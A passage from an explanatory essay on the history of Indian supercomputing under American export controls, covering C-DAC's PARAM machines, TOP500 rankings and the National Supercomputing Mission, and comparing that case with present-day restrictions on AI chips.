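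C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, told Martin and Raghuram that if Indian laboratories bought Crays and neglected their own designs, the United States would very likely once again refuse to sell India its latest supercomputers.

### The tests of 1998 and the sanctions

Washington tightened the controls again, much sooner than Raju may have expected. The first restrictions had little to do with India. After the 1996 rules took effect, American companies sent computers to China and Russia without the required licences, including 17 that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. In November 1997 Congress passed a law requiring companies to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a Tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object, and they had to check afterwards that the computer was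 where it should be. India was in Tier 3, so the rules covered it too.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 brought sanctions aimed at India itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration put all pending applications for India and Pakistan on hold and announced that it intended to deny applications for certain high-performance computers. According to FindLaw's *US Sanctions on India and Pakistan Likely To Have Broad Impact*, American high-tech firms had lobbied to confine the ban to "particularly sensitive" nuclear items, and had worried that they would not even be able to send spare parts for equipment already in India.

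In November 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration published a rule under which it would deny all Indian buyers any item controlled for nuclear reasons except computers, which it would review under a separate policy. Exporters had little time to adjust, since goods already on their way had to leave the United States by midnight on 17 December, according to *India/Pakistan Inquiries*, a page of official guidance.

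The United States withheld computers from India again in 1998, when India had been making its own for seven years, so PARAM had probably not convinced Washington that doing so was useless. But according to BIS, the government imposed the 1998 sanctions to "send a strong message of concern" about nuclear proliferation, and it could send that message even if India had other ways to get a computer. C-DAC had just unveiled the PARAM 10000, and Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?*, written when the machine was new, called the announcement well timed because it coincided with the new American restrictions.

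### How the limits rose to 190,000 Mtops

The computer restrictions on India did not last long. In December 1999 the American government decided to remove 51 organisations from its list of sanctioned Indian and Pakistani bodies. That month it also let companies export computers to India without individual licences again, within the Tier 3 limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). On 22 September 2001 President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions from the 1998 tests, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan* (2001). At the time, following the attacks of 11 September, the United States wanted help from both countries against terrorism.

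Meanwhile, the limits for all Tier 3 countries were rising quickly. The table shows the main steps as they applied to India. The sanctions added restrictions until 1999, and buyers on the government's list of suspect organisations faced stricter rules throughout.

| Date | Limit for India |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
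| February 2000 | 6,500 Mtops for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 Mtops |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 Mtops |
| March 2002 | 190,000 Mtops |

Many officials and researchers were losing faith in the controls. The Stanford group's 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that they were still workable but "much weaker than in the past". It was becoming hard to find an important military use that needed a fast computer, that a country of concern was likely to pursue, and that Washington could still prevent. In December 2000 GAO called the system ineffective in the title of a report.

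The following month Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because there was no longer a meaningful way to set them. He kept them because the 1997 law required it, and asked the next administration to seek the law's repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted against repeal by 217 to 207. From that December, companies could export computers of up to 190,000 Mtops to India without a licence or a special exception. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported in January 2006 that faster ones still needed a licence. By then the United States and its partners had agreed to replace Mtops with a new measure of speed, but American regulators had not yet adopted it.

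The size of the 2002 increase shows that the limits had come to follow American products closely. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the introduction of Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the increase. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 Mtops, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000, exactly the new limit. In 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, at least three times the rating American officials had given PARAM six years earlier.

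## How did Indian supercomputing fare once imports resumed?

Indian supercomputing grew a great deal after the United States relaxed its controls, but it ran mostly on American processors, and C-DAC did not build most of the country's fastest machines. C-DAC continued the PARAM line but made less and less of the hardware itself. By 2020 it was installing complete servers designed by NVIDIA, an American chip company, though it has since gone back to designing its own. India still has no processor that can compete with NVIDIA's or Intel's, and PARAM never became a large export business.

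### From chips to complete servers

C-DAC had found the PARAM 8000's processors too slow within months of delivering it, so it designed a later model, the PARAM 9000, to accept new processors easily. It first demonstrated the PARAM 9000 in 1994. Different versions used the SuperSPARC II and UltraSPARC from Sun Microsystems and the Alpha from Digital Equipment, both American companies. Sun and Digital used the same chips in their own computers and had to keep improving them to stay in business, so C-DAC got faster processors without paying to develop them.

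C-DAC bought complete Sun servers, each with two UltraSPARC II processors, as the nodes of the PARAM 10000, which it unveiled in 1998. C-DAC itself contributed the software and PARAMNet, the network that joined the servers. A PARAMNet port carried 400 million bits per second in each direction, 40 times the rate of a transputer link. The full system had about 160 processors and a peak of 100 Gflops, roughly a hundred times that of the PARAM 8000. It sustained 38 Gflops on LINPACK, a standard test that solves a large set of equations. The basic version had four servers and a peak of 6.4 Gflops.

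Down To Earth called the PARAM 10000 Asia's second-fastest computer, but doubted that it deserved the fuss. The magazine pointed out that the machine's architecture was developed from earlier PARAMs and that American computers were ten times faster. The claim about Asia cannot be right, because Japan's CP-PACS had sustained 368 Gflops on LINPACK in 1996. It may have started as a statement that India was the second Asian country, after Japan, to build a machine of this class.

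The doubts about a breakthrough were better founded, and C-DAC's chief technical officer, Eknath, shared them. His claim that C-DAC had done the work without foreign collaboration is fair if buying servers from Sun doesn't count as collaboration. C-DAC had aimed to reach 100 Gflops by 1998, and the magazine reported that it did so six months early.

The next target was a thousand Gflops, or one teraflops. In December 2002 C-DAC delivered PARAM Padma, built from IBM servers with Power4 processors and connected by a faster version of PARAMNet. In June 2003 Padma entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers by LINPACK speed. TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* lists it at 169th, with 532 Gflops sustained and a peak of 992, just short of the target. C-DAC then added 32 processors, which raised the peak above one teraflops, but Padma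 still fell to 258th by November.

Padma, often described as the first Indian supercomputer in the ranking, may have been the first that Indians built, but it wasn't the fastest in India. The June 2003 list had two Indian entries with a combined speed of 1,158 Gflops, so the other one must have sustained about 626, compared with Padma's 532.

The table shows what C-DAC bought for its main machines from 1998 on. A petaflops (Pflops) is a thousand teraflops.

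| Machine | Processors | Supplier of the servers or system | LINPACK speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM 10000, 1998 | Sun | Sun | 38 Gflops |
| PARAM Padma, 2002–03 | IBM | IBM servers, C-DAC system | 532 Gflops |
| PARAM Yuva, 2008 | Intel | Hewlett-Packard | 38 Tflops |
| PARAM Yuva II, 2013 | Intel | Netweb Technologies (India) | 388 Tflops |
| PARAM Siddhi-AI, 2020 | AMD and NVIDIA | NVIDIA servers, Bull (France) | 4.6 Pflops |
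| AIRAWAT, 2023 | AMD and NVIDIA | NVIDIA servers, Netweb Technologies | 8.5 Pflops |
| PARAM Rudra-104, 2026 | Intel and NVIDIA | C-DAC | 7.0 Pflops |

C-DAC kept working on networks for longer than on nodes. It developed a third PARAMNet for Yuva, with its own communication chip and a 48-port switch. TOP500 lists Yuva with InfiniBand, a standard network that any supercomputer maker could buy, so Yuva may have had both. TOP500 also lists InfiniBand for every later C-DAC machine in the table.

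By 2012 C-DAC was running an IBM computer more than three times as fast as Yuva. In 2013 C-DAC got Yuva II working in three months for 160 million rupees, less than half the budget of its first mission even before adjusting for 25 years of inflation. Yuva II's peak speed was about half a million times that of the PARAM 8000, and almost all of that improvement came from the chip makers.

### Who supplied India's fastest computers

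Computational Research Laboratories, a Tata company in Pune, built the highest-ranked Indian supercomputer so far, EKA, in 2007 from Hewlett-Packard servers with Intel processors. EKA ranked fourth in the world that November, and no Indian machine has come close to that position since. It sustained 118 Tflops, whereas all of India's entries in the previous list totalled 46 Tflops.

Forecasters went back to buying foreign computers. BARC's ANUPAM had taken over their work in December 1999, but every computer that TOP500 lists at NCMRWF, the centre that received the original Cray, came from a foreign supplier. These are IBM machines from 2009 and 2013, a Cray XC40 called Mihir from 2018, and Arunika, made by the French company Bull, from 2024. At the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology in Pune, TOP500 also lists IBM computers from 2010 and 2013, a larger Cray XC40 called Pratyush from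 2018, and another Bull machine, Arka, from 2024. IISc, which had given up on its Cray in 1992, also bought an XC40 in 2015.

Pratyush had a peak of 4 Pflops, about 17 million times that of the X-MP/14. It ranked 39th in June 2018. Two Indian computers had ranked higher before it. EKA had been fourth, and an IBM computer at the same institute as Pratyush had been 37th in June 2013. Business Standard nevertheless wrote that Pratyush had moved India from the high 300s into the top 50 for the first time, probably because it compared Pratyush only with the latest position of the IBM computer, which had fallen to 369th by November 2017.

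AIRAWAT, an artificial intelligence computer at C-DAC, ranked 75th on the TOP500 list in June 2023. Its 8.5 Pflops came partly from PARAM Siddhi-AI, which C-DAC had joined to the new equipment. The electronics ministry planned to expand AIRAWAT to 1,000 "AI petaflops", according to Governance Now's *India's ‘AIRAWAT’ ranks 75th in top 500 Supercomputing List*. That unit counts calculations on shorter, less precise numbers, which a GPU (a processor first developed for graphics) can do much faster. AIRAWAT already had 410 AI petaflops, about thirty times its ordinary peak of 13 Pflops. TOP500 still listed it at 8.5 Pflops in June 2026, so either the expansion had not happened or C-DAC had not submitted a new result.

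Shakti Cloud, now the fastest Indian machine in the TOP500 ranking, belongs to a private company, Yotta Data Services. The company built it in Mumbai from Dell servers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* lists its speed as 84.3 Pflops and its first ranking as 28th, in November 2025. It is ten times as fast as AIRAWAT, which some outdated accounts still call India's fastest computer.

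The table gives the highest known Indian ranking on selected lists. The newer counts are minimums because they include only the entries recorded for C-DAC, the two weather institutions and Yotta.

| List | Best Indian machine | Rank | Main suppliers | Indian systems among the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | EKA | 4 | Hewlett-Packard, Intel | 9 (1.8%) |
| June 2013 | Tropical meteorology institute's IBM | 37 | IBM, Intel | 11 (2.2%) |
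| June 2018 | Pratyush | 39 | Cray, Intel | 5 (1.0%) |
| June 2020 | Pratyush | 66 | Cray, Intel | 2 (0.4%) |
| November 2020 | PARAM Siddhi-AI | 62 | Bull, NVIDIA | At least 3 |
| June 2023 | AIRAWAT | 75 | Netweb, NVIDIA | At least 4 |
| June 2025 | AIRAWAT | 162 | Netweb, NVIDIA | At least 6 |
| November 2025 | Shakti Cloud | 28 | Dell, NVIDIA | At least 6 |
| June 2026 | Shakti Cloud | 32 | Dell, NVIDIA | At least 7 |
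| November 2026 | Shakti Cloud | 35 | Dell, NVIDIA | Not known |

India's count on the TOP500 list peaked at 12 systems in November 2013 and had fallen to two by June 2020. The count rises and falls because Indian institutions buy large computers in bursts, and a computer that nobody upgrades soon drops down the list. AIRAWAT ran at the same speed for three years and fell from 75th to 211th, an average of about 23 places every six months. Shakti Cloud lost only three places in November 2026, partly because only 27 systems on that list were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

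India's share of the TOP500 list is still small. *TOP500 June 2026*, a summary of that month's list, counts 162 American systems, 44 Japanese, 41 German, 30 Chinese and at least seven Indian. Those seven sustained about 121 Pflops, more than two-thirds of it from Shakti Cloud. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives the total for the whole list as 18,730 Pflops, so India had about 0.65 per cent of the list's computing power. The list omits some computers because owners choose whether to submit a result.

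### The National Supercomputing Mission

The Indian government launched the National Supercomputing Mission in April 2015 with 45 billion rupees, then about $730 million. C-DAC and IISc, which run it for two government departments, were to install 73 supercomputers by 2022. In the first phase, Indian components would make up 60 per cent of each machine. Machines in the second phase were to have an Indian-designed processor by April 2021, and those in the third would be fully Indian, with a goal of 45 Pflops.

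The mission's budget was 27 times that of C-DAC's first mission in dollars, but it had to cover much more. If the whole budget had gone on hardware, it would have allowed $10 million for each of the 73 machines, the price of the single Cray that IISc had ordered. The budget also had to pay for training, software and research. It was well below the $2.5 billion that the government had proposed to spend on supercomputing between 2012 and 2017.

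The mission's first machine assembled in India, PARAM Shivay in Varanasi, was not installed until 2019, four years into a seven-year programme. Between 2019 and 2023 the mission put 28 systems into service, with a combined 24.8 petaflops, though 13 of them had less than half a petaflops each. In September 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi dedicated three more, the PARAM Rudra machines in Pune, Delhi and Kolkata. On the same day, Deccan Herald reported, he dedicated the French-built Arka and Arunika, as forecasters were still buying imported machines.

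By September 2026 the mission had deployed 40 supercomputers with a combined capacity of 68 petaflops, according to IANS's *India’s supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). That was 33 machines short of the target, four years after the deadline. The capacity is more impressive, because the 12 machines added since 2023 contributed nearly two-thirds of it, if the 2023 and 2026 counts follow the same rules. Nine more machines, with over 55 petaflops, were on the way in June, according to *National Supercomputing Mission* (2026), a conference talk on the programme. Even with those, the mission would have only 48 machines. The talk also mentioned plans for a second mission aimed at exascale computing, meaning a thousand petaflops or more.

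The average machine in the mission has a capacity of 1.7 Pflops, while a computer needed to sustain 2.66 to enter the TOP500 in June 2026, which is why India has 40 new supercomputers but so few in the ranking. Building many smaller machines is defensible, because a student in Varanasi or Guwahati gets more from a modest computer on campus than from a distant share of a very large one. By 2023, more than 5,900 researchers from over 100 institutions had used the mission's machines. But the government did not get a machine for problems that need very large amounts of computing at once. Shakti Cloud sustains more than the combined capacity of the mission's 40 systems.

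### C-DAC's own servers and the missing processor

PARAM Rudra is named after the Rudra server, which C-DAC designed for it. Indian electronics companies, including VVDN, Avalon and Kaynes, worked with C-DAC to develop and make the machines, much as other Indian firms had made boards for the PARAM 8000. Two Rudra systems in Bengaluru entered the TOP500 in June 2026, both with C-DAC listed as the vendor. Before then, PARAM Padma was the last machine at C-DAC's own centres to be listed that way.

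Both Bengaluru systems use Intel Xeon processors, and one of them, Rudra-104, also has NVIDIA A100 GPUs. C-DAC had installed the same GPU model in PARAM Siddhi-AI in 2020, so the model was at least six years old when Rudra-104 entered service in 2026. In June 2026, TOP500 ranked Rudra-104 at 246th and Rudra-103 at 318th. Rudra-103 was 341st in November.

C-DAC has also designed a network, Trinetra, but both Bengaluru systems use InfiniBand. Business Standard's *C-DAC partners with MosChip and Socionext* named Trinetra among the technologies C-DAC had developed by July 2024. C-DAC may be using it in machines that aren't on the list, or may not have been ready to rely on it for two of its largest systems.

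Progress on the processor has been slower. C-DAC announced an early design for its planned supercomputer chip, AUM, with up to 96 cores. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that the chip could reach the market in 2024 and that the programme aimed to reduce India's exposure to export restrictions. But AUM was still being designed in July 2024, when MosChip (2024), an Indian chip-design company, announced that it and the Japanese firm Socionext would work on the design with C-DAC. By then C-DAC had also moved to a newer generation of processor core. No Indian machine known to be in the TOP500 uses an Indian processor, more than five years after the mission's April 2021 deadline for one.

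AUM would be only partly Indian. C-DAC is licensing the cores from Arm, a British company, and plans to have TSMC make the chip in Taiwan with its 5-nanometre process. An Indian design would let C-DAC decide what to put on the chip and when to replace it. But a government able to stop TSMC from making AUM could still cut off the supply, so the project would reduce India's exposure to export restrictions without ending it.

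C-DAC has had more success with VEGA, a family of smaller processors based on RISC-V, an instruction set anyone can use without paying for a licence. It designed VEGA chips mainly for devices such as sensors and controllers, which need far less speed than a supercomputer. The chips give Indian engineers practice in processor design, but C-DAC could not use them to replace the Xeons in Rudra. According to IANS, when the government described the mission's Indian technologies in October 2026, it listed servers, software, cooling systems and networking, but not processors.

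### Why no chip industry followed

In 1996, Bhatkar feared that American companies, by selling to India again, would stop a supercomputer industry from developing there. Imports did take his most demanding customers. The weather institutions went to IBM, Cray and Bull, and Tata went to Hewlett-Packard. C-DAC itself found it cheaper to buy finished servers than to design them, as Goodman and colleagues had predicted.

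C-DAC had used foreign processors from the start, when the controls on complete supercomputers were strictest, so it had little reason to develop its own. Renewed imports therefore cannot explain why India had no competitive processor. The one laboratory that did try to develop one, ANURAG, got much better results once it switched to imported boards.

The small home market is a more convincing explanation. Designing a processor is so expensive that a company must sell very large numbers to recover the money. C-DAC had deployed 52 PARAMs by about 2008. Even if each had 256 processors, like the full PARAM 8000, they would have needed only about 13,000 chips. INMOS made over a million transputers and still could not keep up with Intel. An Indian processor would also have had to sell in other products, such as personal computers or telephones, and India was importing the chips for those too.

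Money also mattered. In the early 1990s India was, if anything, ahead of China, whose Galaxy-II reached less than a third of the PARAM 8600's peak speed. In June 2026 a Chinese computer, LineShine, became the fastest in the world at 2,198 Pflops, about 18 times the combined speed of India's seven known entries. It uses a custom 304-core processor and its own network. China had spent decades building chip design and manufacturing for a much larger electronics industry, while India's supercomputer programme had to develop a processor from a budget that also paid for dozens of university computers. India first learned to connect imported processors, and did it well, but the comparison suggests that this gave it little of what it needed to make them.

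### What lasted

C-DAC had sent only eight of its 52 PARAMs abroad by 2008. It later supplied machines to more countries, including Ghana, Vietnam, Armenia and Kazakhstan, but after the PARAM 10000 it mostly built individual computers for Indian institutions instead of a standard product. Foreign buyers also had less reason to choose a PARAM once its nodes were American servers, since they could buy directly from Sun or IBM. C-DAC had sold its early machines partly on price, but it could not undercut its own suppliers by much.

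PARAS, C-DAC's programming environment, also became less important. MPI became a standard way for parallel computers to pass messages, so scientists could write a program once and run it on machines from many makers. This helped Indian scientists, who no longer depended on C-DAC to convert every program. C-DAC tested Rudra-103 with Intel's compiler, mathematical library and version of MPI, running on Rocky Linux, a free operating system. Engineers often choose the chip maker's software to get the best LINPACK result, so the test does not show what scientists use every day. C-DAC still develops a software stack for its machines.

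The skills lasted better than the products. C-DAC is still designing computers nearly four decades after its foundation, despite losing engineers to Silicon Graphics in the 1990s, and Netweb, a private Indian company, now builds large systems. The National Supercomputing Mission reported that it had trained 175,000 people by 2023, but many of them may have taken only a short course, so the total is weak evidence of how many can design a supercomputer. C-DAC's Rudra server is firmer evidence that the skills lasted, because C-DAC built it after years of not building its own servers.

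## What can the case show about restricting AI chips?

The Cray case shows that a country that is refused a finished supercomputer can build a useful one if it can still buy the processors. It is a poor guide to what happens when a government restricts the processors themselves, as the United States now does with the most powerful GPUs used for artificial intelligence (AI). Indians who argue about AI chips seldom seem to mention the Cray, and are more likely to cite the space and nuclear programmes, where India ended up less dependent on imports.

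### Which precedents Indians cite

The closest recent use of the case is in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026), by an analyst at the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru. It applies India's experience with supercomputers, rockets and nuclear technology to the American controls on AI chips. Goswami thinks denial works only if several countries control the supply together and the target can neither adapt nor find other partners. He argues that India has always overcome such restrictions in the end, though at high cost and after long delays. He therefore doubts that the controls on AI and chips will have much lasting effect.

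His account of supercomputing begins with the sanctions of 1998, when, he says, India had few strengths of its own in the field. But by then C-DAC had been building parallel computers for ten years and had just unveiled the PARAM 10000. His main evidence that India recovered is the National Supercomputing Mission. It started in 2015, more than 13 years after Washington waived the sanctions, so it can hardly have been much of a response to them. The talks over the Cray for weather forecasting would have supported his argument better, since C-DAC was founded so soon after them, but discussing them would also have drawn attention to the imported chips in PARAM.

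In Dataquest's *US imposing restrictions on import of GPUs to India*, Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian computer company HCL, complained that American limits on GPUs would bring back "the old licensing regime to haunt us again". He added that India had succeeded under the earlier controls on space and atomic energy because its engineers created their own technologies.

Other writers cite less encouraging examples. ThePrint's *Lack of an indigenous GPU is a stumbling block* compares GPUs with jet engines, which India has never mastered. A Business Standard column on the 2025 chip rule points out that India's software exporters grew rich on foreign inventions, from the transistor to the Internet, without the government supplying any firm with processors. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, wants India to make more of its own hardware, but his model is ASML, the Dutch company that makes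 the most advanced chipmaking machines.

People may have stopped citing PARAM in the argument because it doesn't clearly support anyone's position. India launches satellites on its own rockets, but its fastest computers run on American chips, so someone arguing that denial leads to self-reliance has better examples than PARAM.

### India under the AI chip rules

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. Bhandari explains that the framework exempted eighteen countries, mostly close allies and chipmaking centres. India was not among them, and according to Rising Kashmir its imports were capped at the equivalent of 50,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs through 2027.

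The cap was looser than it sounds. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) calculated that an Indian company with a special American authorisation could have deployed 100,000 H100s in 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. Business Standard's columnist noted that any firm could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without regulation, or rent servers abroad. That many H100s would have cost over $40 million, at about $25,000 each.

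The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework (Pradhan 2025, *From Diffusion to Discretion*). The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* attributes the decision to a compliance burden that made the rule look unenforceable and to the harm the rule would do to relations with countries such as India. India's ability to make its own chips was not among the reasons, just as PARAM was not among the known reasons for raising the limits in the 1990s.

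The framework may still have some legal force. Bhandari reports that GAO decided the announcement was itself a rule and had to go to Congress before it could take effect. But India has been able to buy chips. In February 2026, Business Today (2026) described an interim trade deal with Washington as protecting India's supply of GPUs. That November, the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). India was not on the list. Just Security still describes India as an in-between partner, for which export licences take longer than they do for America's closest allies.

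The Indian government has mostly responded by helping its researchers and companies use imported chips. It approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, ten months before the American framework, so the cap cannot have caused it. The mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion), including nearly 46 billion for computing power. It originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in Outlook Business' *India to Have Own GPUs in 3 to 4 Years* that it had reached 14,000 after a year, while India's biggest supercomputer had only 650. The mission now has 38,231 GPUs, which start-ups and universities can hire for about 65 rupees an hour each, according to Lokmat Times. Most of these GPUs are made by NVIDIA.

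An Indian GPU is still only a plan. In 2025, Vaishnaw promised one within three or four years. He later discussed this "sovereign" processor with NVIDIA, as Outlook Business' *Vaishnaw Discusses Manufacturing of Sovereign, High-End GPUs in India With Nvidia Officials* reports. Working with NVIDIA would be a sensible way to learn, but a chip that depended on an American company's designs would do little to protect India from an American ban.

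A brief loss of access to AI software seems to have alarmed Indian officials more than the cap on chips. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, said India would have to become self-reliant, Outlook Business reported. The Indian government asked the institute to find the gaps in its AI strategy, according to Free Press Journal. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics ministry, sought American assurances against abrupt cut-offs, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

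The cut-off lasted 19 days. By the time it ended, people in India were proposing an annual fund of 500 billion rupees, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Each year's funding would be nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget. The proposals are some evidence that being denied technology still makes Indians more willing to spend, although C-DAC actually received money and this fund was only proposed.

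### How far the comparison holds

Washington withheld a complete computer in 1987, and nothing suggests that it or London tried to keep transputers from India. The 2025 framework restricted the GPUs themselves, so an Indian company could not have escaped it by importing loose chips and building its own servers, the way C-DAC built PARAM from imported transputers. The equivalent in 1988 would have been a ban on selling microprocessors to India, which would have left C-DAC with almost nothing to build from.

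C-DAC made up for slow processors by using a lot of them, and the framework would have made that harder too. For the chips it covered, the limits applied to total processing power, so a buyer could not have gained more computing power by choosing a larger number of weaker chips. The Takshashila Institution estimated that the company entitled to 100,000 H100s could instead have had about 43,500 of the newer B200s, which are more than twice as powerful.

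AI chips also come from fewer suppliers. C-DAC could choose between several companies' processors, whereas NVIDIA has more than 80 per cent of the GPU market. ThePrint notes that three companies, none of them Indian, make the memory for the NVIDIA chips used to train India's own AI models.

AI software is easier to find elsewhere. Takshashila Institution (2026) argues that "deny chips, deny AI" no longer holds, partly because India can use open Chinese models without buying Chinese hardware. Open models help a country that wants to use AI, but it still needs chips to run them, and many more to train large models of its own.

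India has also found another source of computing power. In the 1980s Japan promised Washington that it would attach conditions to its supercomputer sales, but in July 2026 it agreed to let Indian researchers use one of its government's supercomputers. In *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan*, Sahdev (2026) describes the deal as a bet that India can make itself too useful for its partners to cut off, since Japan wants Indian software engineers in return. Japan owns the machine, however, and could withdraw access.

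The performance gap between Indian and American computing is much wider now than it was in PARAM's time. A PARAM 8600 took a little over twice as long as the Delhi Cray to run the weather model, which was slow but close enough to be worth improving. The Indian company Sarvam used roughly 4,000 NVIDIA chips to build the models it released in February 2026, according to ThePrint. xAI, an American company, already had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster by January 2025. Sahdev puts the total capacity of India's data centres at about 1.28 gigawatts and says American companies are planning single AI campuses of a gigawatt each.

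Whether a substitute for restricted chips is adequate depends on what India wants the computers for. A ten-day weather forecast has a fixed deadline, so any machine that meets it is fast enough. A model that answers questions in Tamil or Marathi can be useful without being the best. But a company competing with the leading American models needs more computing power whenever its rivals buy more, so a substitute that was adequate one year could be inadequate the next.

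India is better off than it was in 1987 on the last point, whether the buyer can get a weaker or supervised version. It could have bought tens of thousands of H100s even under the cap, without accepting guards. But supervision may be returning in a milder form, since NVIDIA reportedly keeps a whitelist of approved customers. The consultant Devroop Dhar says in Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access* that this means examining the end user and "the expected workload". The American guards in Delhi watched for much the same things.

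A seller can quickly withdraw the weaker version, as happened in China. NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in its third quarter, then said in November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026). Chips already delivered will keep working, but a customer who rents computing power or a model from abroad has no such assurance, as Indian users of Fable 5 found in June.

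### Would a real chip ban have produced an Indian chip?

Someone who believes in the precedent could answer that PARAM's imported chips strengthen the case. The trouble over the Cray probably helped C-DAC get a large budget and a deadline, and it left C-DAC with users who had no better option. India put this effort into complete computers because it had trouble buying them. It could buy processors, so it had little reason to make them. If Washington had blocked processors too, India might have put the same money and urgency into designing one, and its laboratories would have had to buy it even if it was slow.

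China is closer to testing this than India ever was. Goswami expects the controls to set China's chipmakers back severely for three to five years, but he thinks those companies will be making chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030, partly because China's home market is so large.

India had a much smaller market, and its experience of designing processors was discouraging. ANURAG, the defence laboratory, got much better results from imported boards than from its own arithmetic chip. Even now, the IndiaAI Mission's 38,231 GPUs would be a small number over which to spread the cost of designing a competitive chip, and India could not yet manufacture one. The country's first chip factory, which Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat, was aiming in 2026 for trial production with a 28-nanometre process, while the best AI chips use processes of three or four nanometres, according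 to Rising Kashmir, which predicts that closing the gap will take a decade or more.

A captive market would not have solved the software problem either. PARAM's users had to rewrite their programs, and most AI developers today write for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. Bhandari says AI chip start-ups have often struggled because developers did not want to rewrite their software for a new design. He is more hopeful about newer chips that work with CUDA, and about advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together and which India could do with a much older manufacturing process.

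Money is also a bigger obstacle now. C-DAC's first budget was larger than the price of the Cray that India bought, so India could afford a serious attempt at a substitute. According to Rising Kashmir's *The Sovereignty Mirage*, the five largest American cloud companies expected to make capital investments of $660 billion to $720 billion in 2026, about three-quarters of it for AI. The total is at least 550 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Even with good foreign chips and a large enough budget in the early 1990s, C-DAC built a machine that was useful to its customers but much slower than the world's fastest.
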